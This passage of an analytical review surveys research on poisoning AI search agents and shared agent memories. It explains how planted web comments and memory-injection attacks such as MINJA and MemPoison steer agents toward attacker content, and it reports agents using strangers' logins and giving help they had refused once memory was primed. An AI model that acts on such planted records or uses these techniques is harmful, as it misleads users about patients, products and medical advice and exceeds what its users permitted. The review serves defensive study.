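The largest single test used 460 questions about supplements, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from Reddit posts about compounds with little evidence behind them, most of them not approved by the FDA. They used Co-STORM with snippets and planted text about a compound that does not exist. The agent saw the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports, or 46.5% of those 99 and 10% of all 460. When the agent saw the text, it repeated it at almost the same rate as in the main test. The overall rate fell because the questions were more varied, so the planted text reached the agent less often.

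A mention is also weaker than a recommendation. In the example the researchers print, the report says some users had switched to the invented compound and felt better. A reader might still take that as a reason to look for it.

### From test agents to commercial products

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the planted texts and every report in these experiments. Current models may be less likely to accept claims about an unknown brand, but nobody has rerun WARP with them. However, CorruptRAG's documents still often misled Korn's searching agent, which ran on the newer GPT-5-mini.

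Zhang and colleagues could observe commercial systems but not intervene in their searches, which run on the companies' servers. They put the same 176 questions to Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research and counted the citations. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748). In every topic, Gemini cited at least one such page repeatedly.

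Gemini therefore has the same opening that WARP exploits in the open-source agents, though it is unknown whether Gemini would repeat a planted sentence. OpenAI's figure is harder to interpret because the system may avoid such pages, or it may read them and cite something else. It cited about four sources per report, against Gemini's 29. The paper also quotes an industry count of over 4 billion citations that ranks Reddit first among the sites cited by ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above its search results), so a low rate in one OpenAI product may not hold for another.

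Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, based on a contest that never happened. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain also invented a list of traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's summary described two of them.

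According to it-daily's *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*, the marketer Deana Burke bought a web address for $11.25, built a three-page site for a deodorant that does not exist, added one blog post and left both alone for 30 days. With web search on, ChatGPT then named the deodorant first in all four answers she collected about skin irritation from common ingredients. ChatGPT never named the deodorant for 13 broader queries or with web search off, and Claude and Gemini never named it.

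Each of these cases proves that a live product can repeat something a stranger made up, which no simulation can prove, but the cases don't establish how often this happens. Even if Burke's four answers were independent, a true rate of 47% would produce four out of four about once in twenty tries. They may not be independent. Dataiads, a company that sells product-data services, points out that the four answers came from only two queries, and that ChatGPT's answers also depend on the account and its saved memory. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a test by the marketing agency Fractl in which about half the recommended brands changed when the testers asked the same question twice.

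Both demonstrators also chose topics with little competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data show practically no searches for hot-dog-eating journalists. Burke's invention worked on narrow questions but failed on broad ones, where established brands already filled the answers. When a Business Insider reporter published a rival hot-dog ranking with herself on top, the assistant she tested still named Germain. He thinks his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to debunk it, had strengthened his position.

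Neither of them edited anyone else's page, so they tested how readily assistants believe a new website, not WARP's central step. A case reported in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) comes closer. Members of a Reddit group devoted to feeding false information to AI systems posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June 2026. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim when users asked about it. But this was a coordinated effort by many people, and WARP's claim is that one comment can be enough.

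To better estimate the risk on live products, researchers would need to ask many questions and count the failures. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, by Landymore (2026), reports such a count for a related problem. The company Podqi asked three assistants where to buy goods from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky shop, such as one impersonating a real retailer, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Nobody has published a similar count for planted comments.

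### Filters on the agent's side

The simplest defence is to block all user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight platforms in Co-STORM and reran all 176 questions. The agent didn't search more to compensate, and the average number of sources it used per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. An automated judge scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26.

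Blocking lowered the score by only 0.04 points, yet the researchers write in the abstract that it "degrades the quality of generated reports". They argue that the metric is insensitive because it mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, so a smooth report without any first-hand experience can still score well. They are probably right, but then the experiment doesn't show how much blocking reduces quality, and the claim that it does rests on argument. Human readers could settle the question by comparing restaurant or cancellation advice written with and without the blocked sources. For medical questions, an operator might reasonably block the sources without waiting for that comparison.

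Blocking is also incomplete, because a fixed list of eight platforms misses smaller forums and would not have stopped Germain or Burke, who used their own websites.

Filters that look for odd text did worse. A common one uses perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Passages that an algorithm has tuned word by word often contain strange sequences and score high, but WARP's sentences come from a language model and read smoothly. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones of similar length, and the altered snippets had lower perplexity on average. A filter that discards high-perplexity text would therefore tend to remove real people's comments and keep the advertising. Discarding low-perplexity text instead would hardly help, and it would penalise people who write well. Given one snippet of each kind, the best of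 three detectors would pick out the altered one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A language model could instead read each snippet and judge whether someone had planted it. The researchers calculated how many extra model calls this would take, but not how accurate it would be. Checking only user-generated content would increase model calls by 7–11%, and checking everything would increase them by 33–61%. The smaller increase seems acceptable, so this option remains open until someone tests how many planted sentences the model would catch and how many honest recommendations it would discard.

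The last filter compares the finished report with a clean one. Embedding similarity between an attacked report and the clean report on the same question averaged 0.86–0.89, depending on the agent. Clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged 0.72–0.80, but these would be expected to differ more, so two clean reports on the same question would have made a fairer baseline. The filter still wouldn't help in practice, because adding one product name leaves the rest of a report unchanged and an operator has no clean copy to compare it with.

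### Moderators as the last check

If agents can't recognise a planted comment, they depend largely on someone removing it before they read it. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Hal Triedman, one of the WARP researchers, says that language models "export their trust" to the volunteers who moderate sites like Reddit and Wikipedia. Those volunteers now have to deal with people who write online text so that AI systems will pick it up and repeat it, which marketers call AI-engine optimisation or generative engine optimisation. Much of this is ordinary publicity, but some is closer to fraud. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) describes a Chinese chatbot that recommended a non-existent wristband with "quantum-entanglement sensors", a nonsense phrase that someone had deliberately published online.

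The subreddit r/biohackers covers supplements and experimental drugs and has roughly 830,000 members by PYMNTS's count. In late May 2026, its moderators banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because companies selling these products were using the forum to influence AI answers, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) adds that members may still discuss both subjects in weekly threads. Those threads accept comments, and WARP requires only a comment. It is not known whether the ban changed any assistant's answers.

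One of the forum's moderators gave 404 Media an example of the problem. Someone posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol. After other people had replied, the poster edited the original message to add a link to the app, supposedly because readers kept asking for it. A check at the time of posting would have missed the link because it had not been added yet. The moderator, who believes that the app's makers wrote the post, eventually deleted the thread.

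Reddit told AdNews that its recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day, have caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, and have cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. These are the company's own figures, without the totals needed to judge them. They also measure what people see, but a comment that few people read can still be in a thread that an agent retrieves every day.

Rules written for human readers can fail to cover this kind of harm. Reddit took no action against the group behind the rabies story because its posts are "clearly satire". A person would see the joke, but DuckDuckGo's summary presented it as news. Google's AI Overviews similarly recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke.

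Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted comments survive, so their results describe the case where every one does. If moderators removed half of them before an agent searched, the mention rates across all reports would fall by about half. Search engines update their indexes with a delay, which could protect readers from a comment that moderators delete quickly, but could also keep a deleted comment in search results for a while.

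The survival of planted text probably varies between communities. The paper cites research on Reddit by Corsi and colleagues, who found that members moderated much more in subreddits with well-established rules, while other communities consistently upvoted low-credibility posts. An attacker would prefer the second kind of community, but can only use pages that the agents retrieve.

Wikipedia's editors can see and reverse every change to an article, so an obvious advertisement on a busy page may not last long. A patient contributor can keep false text up much longer on quieter pages. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a single editor of the Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history. The hoax went undiscovered for more than ten years, until 2022. WARP's results are little evidence of how an agent would treat such an article, because GEOSTORM only added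 text to existing pages, and few of those were from Wikipedia.

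## Shared memories that mislead without an attacker

Moderators can remove spam and hoaxes, but a store can mislead people even when every contributor is honest. This happens easily in shared memory, because many people who write to it don't realise they are contributing. For example, a user might tell an agent how to lay out her figures, thinking only of her own task. If the agent saves that instruction, it may later apply it to a colleague's task.

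### A correction reused for someone else

MemPrompt, which Madaan and colleagues released in January 2022, is a simple example. GPT-3 answered each question and added a sentence stating how it had interpreted the question. When asked for a word similar to "good", for instance, it gave "wood" because it interpreted the question as being about sound. The user could then explain that "similar to" means similar in meaning. The system stored this correction with the question and attached it to later questions that resembled the first, no matter who asked them.

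In two of the tests, GPT-3 judged whether some behaviour was acceptable. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 60.0% when each correction named a moral category, such as loyalty or harm, and from 34.4% to 45.2% when it stated a general principle. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these gains matter mainly as early evidence that stored feedback could change a model's answers without retraining.

The method assumes that similar questions need the same correction. The experiments couldn't test this across people, because a single simulated user took every correction from the dataset's labels, which gave each situation one correct interpretation. Real users differ, and a songwriter who asks for a word similar to "good" may well want a rhyme such as "wood". Madaan and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only one user at a time. They warned that some real users would give harmful feedback on purpose, and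 that feedback from communities with different beliefs could conflict.

### Honest records that produce wrong answers

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem unintentional cross-user contamination. It occurs when an agent reuses information from one user's honest interaction for another user, who gets a worse result because the information was valid only in its original setting.

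They distinguish three types of contamination. In semantic contamination, the agent adopts one user's reading of an ambiguous term, such as taking "last year" to mean the past 12 months instead of the calendar year. In transformation contamination, it adopts a way of processing results, such as rounding costs. In procedural contamination, it adopts a way of working, such as counting each patient once when the next user wants every procedure counted.

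The researchers ran each later task with and without the earlier user's record in the shared memory. They used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the record, so they could attribute a changed result to the record with some confidence. They wrote 34 local rules by hand, paired each with up to three later tasks, and ran every pair three times.

The researchers tested two systems, both running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital patients by writing database code, and it saves each question with some background knowledge and the code that answered it. They ran it on two public collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other system, MURMUR, simulates a workplace on the messaging service Slack, where the agent sees the full history of its conversations with everyone.

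The table gives the share of later runs that the earlier user's rule changed. The second figure in each cell is the share after a cleaning step, in which a language model rewrote each record before storage to remove local rules.

| Type of rule | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
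| All | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

Without cleaning, the overall rates range from 57% to 71%, partly because the test made exposure almost certain. EHRAgent's memory held only the earlier user's record and four original ones, and the agent retrieved four of the five for each question. A random draw would include the earlier user's record 80% of the time, and the researchers also worded the two questions similarly. On Slack, the agent always saw the whole history. The rates are therefore close to Pr[effect given exposure]. If a larger memory returned the record for one in ten relevant questions, a 60% effect would change about 6% of their answers.

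The researchers also chose rules that would cause a checkable error, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary note does harm. Some rates come from very few runs, and the 83% for Slack appears to be 10 out of 12. For Slack, GPT-4o judged whether the agent's behaviour reflected the earlier rule, which is a looser test than whether the user got a worse result.

A user would often have no reason to suspect a failure, because the agent usually gave a wrong answer instead of visibly breaking. On eICU, 98% of the failures without cleaning were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. On MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41% of failures, probably because that database is more complicated and altered code is more likely to break.

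### Why cleaning worked better on conversations than on code

On Slack, a local rule exists only as sentences in the conversation. In one test, a user and the agent agreed that the #general channel was for official announcements only. Another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, and the agent posted it in #random instead. Once the cleaning step had deleted the sentences containing a rule like this, the agent had little left to follow.

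EHRAgent's records store a user's rule in both the question and the code. Suppose a user asks for the most frequent procedures and wants each patient counted once for a utilisation review. The cleaning step removes the counting instruction from the question, but the stored code still counts distinct patients. When someone else asks for the most frequent procedures, the agent retrieves the cleaned question and copies its code, with no visible hint that the code follows a special rule.

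More of the rule survives when the agent relies more heavily on old code. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent copied more on MIMIC-III because the database has 17 tables and over half the queries need at least three of them, which makes fresh code harder to write. This would explain why cleaning almost eliminated transformation errors on eICU but removed only about a third of them on MIMIC-III. Procedural rules were the hardest to remove from EHRAgent's records. A way of working can shape the whole query, whereas a rounding rule may sit in one function that a program could find and delete.

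Stored code can also preserve the agent's own mistakes. One user asked for the size of the change in a patient's respiration between the first and last measurements, but the agent's code subtracted the lowest of all the measurements from the highest. After cleaning, a later user who asked for the signed change got 26 instead of −1. Yang and colleagues count this as a local rule that survived in the code, but the method was wrong for the first user's question too, so recording whose rule it was would not have corrected it.

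### Finding the missing fact

Suppose an analyst asks a shared agent how much her company paid a supplier in March. She wants the figure in thousands for slides she is preparing for the board. The agent saves a note: "Supplier payments: round to the nearest thousand." A week later, a colleague asks whether the March payment matches the supplier's invoice. The invoice is for £48,350, but the company paid £47,620. The agent retrieves the note, rounds both amounts to £48,000 and reports that they match, so the colleague misses an underpayment of £730.

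The note omits the date of the instruction, the person who gave it and its purpose. The error came from omitting the purpose, since "for the board slides" would show that the instruction didn't apply to the invoice check, whoever asked for it. Adding the date wouldn't help, because a week-old rule could easily still apply. Adding the analyst's name might protect her colleague, but if the analyst checked the invoice herself, the name would match and the agent could make the same mistake.

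The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) states the general principle that saving something to shared memory may keep or narrow its scope but must never silently widen it. This note breaks that principle because it covered every supplier payment, when the analyst's instruction covered only one set of slides.

Keeping the purpose is necessary here but may not be enough. Many of the questions that EHRAgent stored included a purpose, such as "for internal dashboards", and the agent could read it before cleaning. The rules still spread to later questions, perhaps because those questions rarely stated a purpose to compare with the stored one. The colleague's request is easier in this respect because he makes clear that he is checking an invoice.

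A shared memory can give an agent someone else's login. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a shared memory of 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task needed, the search returned another user's login. The agents rarely used one. In the main test, one model used another user's login in none of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in 3 of 60 with another. But when the researchers removed the user's own login and presented a stranger's as the user's record, seven models acted in the stranger's account in 80–94% of runs. In a separate comparison, adding the owner's name to otherwise identical notes cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs.

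A label does not always stop an agent from misapplying a preference, though. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* tested a version of its memory system that also retrieved other users' preferences. The system labelled each preference with its source and told the agent not to let other users' preferences override the current user's. In one case, the current user's memory called for extra ice in a milk tea, but the agent ordered it hot because another user had once ordered it that way. An automated audit examined failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences. It confirmed this kind of misuse in 3.5% of failures on a test of everyday services and 3.4% on a coding test, where the rate for one model was 10.7%. These figures may be too low, because the researchers did not measure how many cases the audit missed.

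Checking whether the agent completed the task may not catch such errors. In an experiment in *Who Remembers What?*, agents given the wrong user's personal records completed about as many tasks as before, but followed only 21–33% of the current user's preferences for things such as file names and date formats. With the right user's records, the figure was mostly 84–90%.

Researchers have thus measured several versions of the first cause of bias, in which an agent applies a local rule too widely. Current designs also can't express the scope of some rules. The system in *Who Remembers What?* can share a lesson with one user or with everyone, but not with one team. If the whole finance department rounded its board figures the same way, the system would have to store that rule too narrowly or too broadly.

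### When a few people write most of the records

Answers can also tilt if every record has the right scope but a few people contribute most of them. Suppose 12 colleagues share a memory of 100 records about choosing suppliers. One enthusiast wrote 45 of them, and the other 11 people wrote five each. If all the records match a question equally well and the agent retrieves four, the chance that at least one is the enthusiast's is

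1 − (55 × 54 × 53 × 52) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.91.

The same calculation gives about 0.19 for any one of the other colleagues. The enthusiast may know more than they do, but the search would favour her just as strongly if she knew no more and simply used the agent more often.

None of these studies directly measures whether a few prolific users can crowd out the rest. The closest result comes from *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, whose system normally reserved seven of the ten places in each search for the current user's own preferences. When the researchers removed the reservation and ranked everyone's preferences by similarity alone, the current user's preferences filled fewer than two places on average, and the agent did worse. This shows that the rest of the group can crowd out one person. To test whether a few prolific users can do the same to everyone else, researchers would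 have to keep the number of users fixed and vary how much each one writes.

Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, varied the share of slanted records but not the number of people behind them. The memory held past answers chosen by a judge who preferred long ones, and Liu tested whether an agent that read them would be affected too. Liu detected an effect when 20% of the records were slanted, the smallest share tested. But the effect appeared only in an older DeepSeek model, not in a newer one or in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Liu ran the Claude test only once. The study used only 12 tasks to build the memory and 6 to test it, so it is weak evidence of a general risk.

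Frequency might also affect how a model weighs what it has already retrieved. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the plausible but unmeasured suggestion that a model with no explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour assertive wording or the roles it encounters most often. If so, the enthusiast's records would not only reach the context more often but also carry more weight there.

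Merging similar records reduces the advantage of repetition. In the coding test of *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, a shared memory that only added records grew to between 462 and 493 entries, with seven to nine entries for every cluster of similar wording. A version that could edit, merge and delete records kept between 1 and 40, and agents that used it scored higher. If the enthusiast's 45 records repeated the same few lessons, merging would leave her with only a few entries. It would also erase the evidence that all 45 came from one person, unless the system recorded who contributed to each merged entry.

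### Disagreement stored as one answer

Merging causes a different problem when contributors disagree. The analyst's rounding rule and her colleague's invoice check don't conflict once the agent knows what each is for, but some disagreements remain even when every fact about the records is available. For example, one situation in MemPrompt's ethical test concerns someone at a party who tells their parents they are studying. One user might say the question is about lying, and another that it is about a young adult's privacy.

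MemPrompt would store both corrections but attach only the one that best matched the wording of a later question, so the next person would get an answer based on that correction with no sign that anyone had disagreed. A system that merges records could lose the disagreement even earlier, by combining both views into one entry or replacing the older view with the newer one. In the coding test, one of the edited memories ended up with a single shared entry, drawn from 20 users' histories. It produced the highest score of the three in the comparison, so heavy merging can work well for coding procedures. But a contested moral question would need at least two entries, or one that described the disagreement.

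Madaan and colleagues named this problem in 2022, and it is the least studied of the three. *AIM* (2026), which presents a memory system for several users and agents, notes that the earlier single-user designs it reviews have no way to resolve conflicts between users. The shared-memory experiments described here include people with different preferences, such as for date formats, but each preference is correct for the person who holds it. To measure lost disagreement, researchers would need questions on which contributors split in known proportions, such as 60% to 40%. They could then check whether later answers reported the split, gave only the majority's view, or gave the view of whoever wrote last.

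## Shared memories poisoned through ordinary conversation

The analyst who asked for rounded figures didn't know that her instruction would reach a colleague. Someone who did know could use the same route on purpose, with only the chat box that every user has. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested this with an attack called MINJA, which gets the agent itself to write the attacker's records into memory. Earlier attacks on agent memory had mostly relied on the attacker being able to write records into it directly, which ordinary users can't do.

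### How the agent comes to write the record

MINJA targets agents that save each task as a question followed by the reasoning used to answer it. When a new question arrives, the agent retrieves a few of the most similar records and uses them as worked examples. EHRAgent, the hospital agent from the experiments on accidental contamination, works this way.

Suppose an attacker wants the agent to answer every question about patient A with patient B's data. The ideal record would pair an ordinary question about A with reasoning about B. The agent wouldn't produce that record by itself, because nothing in the question connects A to B.

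The attacker connects A to B by asking a normal question about A and adding a note with a plausible excuse for looking in B's file. The agent accepts the excuse, repeats it as the first step of its reasoning, fetches B's data and saves the exchange. This record isn't much use to the attacker yet. The note makes its question unlike anything a real user would ask, so the search would seldom pick it.

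The attacker therefore asks again with part of the note removed. The agent retrieves its own earlier record, follows the example and restates the excuse, including the part the attacker left out. After four or five rounds the note is gone, so the stored question looks normal on its own, but the agent's reasoning still leads it to patient B. When a doctor later asks about patient A, her question closely resembles the stored one, so the agent retrieves the record and copies its steps.

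The attacker has to know which patient or product the victims will mention and roughly what they will ask, and has to plant the record beforehand. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model is used for search, since MINJA worked about equally well with six different ones. Some agents save a record only when the user is satisfied with the result, but this is a weak check when the user is the attacker.

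### Planting a record and changing an answer

Dong and colleagues tested three agents: EHRAgent, a shopping agent called RAP on a simulated site with 1.18 million real products, and an agent they built to answer multiple-choice exam questions. For each row of the table below, they chose nine pairs, each with a term victims would mention and the substitution the attacker wanted.

For each pair, they mixed 15 attack questions with 50 harmless ones from other users (10 and 30 in the exam test). They then asked 30 new questions that mentioned the victim's term (10 in the exam test).

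| Agent | Model | What the attacker swaps | Planting succeeds | Later answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | Patients | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | Drugs | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP | GPT-4 | Products | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP | GPT-4o | Products | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam agent | GPT-4 | Answer letters | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam agent | GPT-4o | Answer letters | 100% | 68.9% |

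On average, planting succeeded 98.2% of the time and the agent changed 76.8% of later answers. The second figure already accounts for failed plantings, so multiplying the two would understate the attack's effect.

Both figures measure how often the agent produces the attacker's reasoning, which is easier to achieve than the harm itself. *MemAudit* (2026) reruns MINJA to test a method for finding poisoned records, and it counts a shopping attack as a success only if the agent completes the purchase of the attacker's product. The exam attack would also be easy to spot. It moves the answer four letters along the alphabet, so a question with options A to D gets an answer such as F.

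Average accuracy on unrelated questions fell by less than 2 points in the hospital and shopping tests, but by 10 in the exam test. The exam agent read five records for each question, and on average only about 3.2 of those it read for unrelated questions were harmless. When it read eight records, the loss shrank to 4.4 points.

### When the memory already holds genuine records

EHRAgent's memory started with only four records, and the other memories started empty. The attack also added many records, because each round of shortening can leave one. If every round worked, 15 attack questions with four rounds each would leave about 60 planted records about one patient, alongside 54 harmless ones about everything else.

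Dong and colleagues varied the number of harmless questions for three pairs in each test. On MIMIC-III, the share of changed answers fell from 68.9% with 25 harmless questions to 31.1% with 100. It stayed between 82% and 96% on eICU and above 96% in the shopping test. They suggest that the share fell on MIMIC-III because its questions are short and similar across patients, so a harmless record about someone else can outrank a planted one. If so, the number of genuine records that resemble the victim's question matters more than the size of the memory. Even with 100 harmless questions, more than a third of the memory may have been planted.

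Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a hospital agent with only two attack questions at a time. They used one pair of patients and wrote 50 versions of the attacker's note. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Success fell to 6.7% and 0% when the memory started with six genuine records, two of them about the victim.

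Sunil and colleagues' "injection success" seems to be the share of trials in which a planted record reached the context, which differs from MINJA's planting rate. For GPT-4o-mini, injection success fell from 100% to 26.7%. In the trials where a planted record reached the context, the attack's success rate therefore fell from 62% to 25% (6.67 ÷ 26.67). The genuine records both displaced planted ones and made the model less likely to follow those that got through.

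Success rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the agent retrieved ten records and the attacker asked four questions. But the memory held only ten records, six genuine and four planted, so the agent was apparently reading all of it.

This attack is weaker than the original. In Sunil and colleagues' printed examples, the second attack question still contains most of the note, whereas MINJA removes it completely so that the stored question matches a real one. Their agent also searched by counting the single-character changes between two questions, so a leftover note makes the stored question look less similar to a real one. Some of the percentages also can't come from 50 trials, since 6.67% of 50 isn't a whole number. The replication does show that a couple of genuine records about the right patient can matter a great deal. Sunil and colleagues also argue that a hospital's millions of records would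 make the attack very difficult, but most of those would concern other patients. A newly admitted patient might have no genuine records in the agent's memory.

### Memories that keep only selected facts

In many newer memory systems, a language model picks out facts that seem worth keeping, rewords them and saves them as separate entries instead of storing whole exchanges. This can disrupt MINJA's chain of reasoning, because the system may drop some of the steps or split them across entries that the search never retrieves together.

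*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed to get through this selection. The attack plants a harmful claim together with a trigger, a phrase of about three tokens, and aims to change only the answers to questions that contain the phrase. Simply putting the phrase in front of the claim often fails, because the system may discard the phrase as irrelevant, store it separately from the claim, or reword it so that it no longer matches.

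MemPoison links the phrase and the claim in one sentence that makes sense only if both are kept. It also uses a phrase that looks like the name of a person, place or organisation, since models tend to copy names exactly when they summarise. An algorithm adjusts the phrase until all texts containing it have similar embeddings, far from those of ordinary text. The embedding of a question containing the phrase is then close to that of the planted entry, while those of other questions are farther away.

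Wang and colleagues tested personal, medical and financial agents, each with 2,000 harmless entries in memory and 100 test questions. They compared plain storage, which keeps text as written, with three selective systems: A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0. Each range in the table covers the three agents.

| Memory | MINJA | Phrase placed before the claim | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain storage | 6–45% | 48–91% | 92–99% |
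| A-Mem | 11–26% | 10–18% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 1–3% | 0% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 3–14% | 0% | 91–95% |

The middle column uses MemPoison's own phrase, so it shows how much selection hinders an attack that isn't designed to survive it. Selection stopped that version completely on LangMem and Mem0, but the linked sentence got past it with a single planted entry.

The name-like phrase matters too, since success on Mem0 fell to 36–68% without that part of the design. Even among up to 7,000 harmless entries, the search ranked the planted entry first for over 95% of questions containing the phrase. The attack also still worked 90–95% of the time after 40 rounds of harmless conversation in which the system merged, updated or forgot entries.

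The MINJA column is less reliable. Wang and colleagues appear to have planted one MINJA record where the original attack planted dozens, yet they report far more damage to unrelated answers than Dong and colleagues did. With plain storage, the personal agent's accuracy on other questions fell from 93% to 46%, which any operator would notice. One record among 2,000 could hardly cause that drop unless it matched almost every question, so their version of the attack may differ from the original in more than the number of records.

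MemPoison's high rates apply only to questions that contain the phrase. When Wang and colleagues planted the same kind of claim without a phrase, the selective systems stored it in 87–100% of attempts, but it never changed an answer. They suggest that an attacker could get the phrase into conversations by choosing one the victims already tend to use, or by hiding it in a document that a victim asks the agent to summarise, but they didn't measure how often either would work. If the phrase came up in one question out of 500, a 90% success rate would change 0.18% of answers.

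MINJA's victims, by contrast, set off the attack just by naming the patient they are asking about. The InjecMEM attack is similar in that it is triggered by a topic instead of an exact phrase, according to Lin and colleagues. *InjecMEM* (2026) reports that the planted command also works on other versions of the same model. The attack's overall success rate of 35.6% is well below MemPoison's, perhaps partly because matching a whole topic is harder.

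### From a channel message to a colleague's answer

An assistant in a workplace chat is an obvious target for such an attack because it uses one memory for everyone in a channel. Wang and colleagues give the example of Claude Tag, Anthropic's team agent for Slack, which builds up context about a channel and uses it for all members.

Suppose a purchasing team has an assistant of this kind. A member who wants the team to favour a certain supplier mentions, among other chat, that the supplier has passed a quality check with an official-sounding name. The assistant saves this as a fact. Weeks later, a colleague asks which suppliers have passed that check, and the assistant names that supplier. She may never have seen the original message, and posting it required no access that she lacks. An outsider who took over a member's account could do the same.

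Colleagues in the channel could also read the message and object to it, which they can't do when an attacker talks to a shared agent in private. It is unknown how much this helps. Wang and colleagues describe the workplace channel as a realistic setting, but they didn't attack Claude Tag or run an experiment with several people in one channel. Their results show that planted text can survive selection and affect a later session. It follows from the design of a shared memory that this session could belong to a colleague.

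### Stronger models and separate memories

Newer models don't reliably ignore a planted entry once it is in their context. Wang and colleagues tested the MemPoison attack on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and it succeeded 82–95% of the time. These models wrote the answers, while a separate memory system decided what to save.

The results changed when the same model both answered the user and decided what to remember, as in Hermes, an open-source agent. Wang and colleagues planted a harmful medical recommendation disguised as the user's preference, then asked about it in a new session.

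| Model in Hermes | Entry saved | Later answer follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 12% |

Opus 4.6 mostly refused to save the entry, but when it did save it, it followed it about 60% of the time (0.12 ÷ 0.20). Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training helps more when a model decides what to store than when it uses what is already stored. The figures fit that conclusion, but harmful medical advice is the sort of text that safety training teaches a model to distrust. A model might be less suspicious of a false claim about a supplier, and nobody has tested one in Hermes.

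Refusing obvious attempts may not be enough either. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) planted entries through documents instead of chat. In one of its tests, a simple attack got GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to save the text less than 5% of the time, while an algorithmically refined attack succeeded close to 100% of the time. The rates varied greatly with the memory's design. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack whose stored experiences do damage only in combination, so a model that judges entries one at a time could accept all of them.

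MINJA also succeeded over 90% of the time on the exam agent with DeepSeek-R1, a more recent model than GPT-4. But the agent's memory was as empty as the others, so the result doesn't show whether a strong model would follow a planted record when genuine ones contradict it.

Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA between users, because the victim's question no longer retrieves the attacker's records. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over the victim's account, but they didn't test this, and it requires a break-in that can't be done through the chat box alone. Their claim that any user could become an attacker therefore holds only where users share a memory. Where memories are separate, an outsider has to get text into something the victim's assistant reads, such as a web page or an email.

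### Users who shape their own memory

Keeping each user's memory separate doesn't help when the attacker owns the memory. A user can try to persuade an assistant to break its rules in a single conversation, which is usually called jailbreaking. If the assistant has long-term memory, the user can first mention a harmless-sounding job, hobby or project in earlier sessions, and the assistant saves it. Later the user makes a request that the assistant should refuse, and the saved background makes it look legitimate. Neither the memory nor the request contains a command to ignore the rules.

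Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Similarity* with 750 test cases, six models, three memory systems and OpenClaw, a personal agent. A classifier model judged whether the assistant had given help it should have refused.

| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.0% | 33.6–42.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.0% | 18.0–22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 16.8–29.7% |
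| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0% | 8.3–11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 17.5–22.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 11.2–14.0% |

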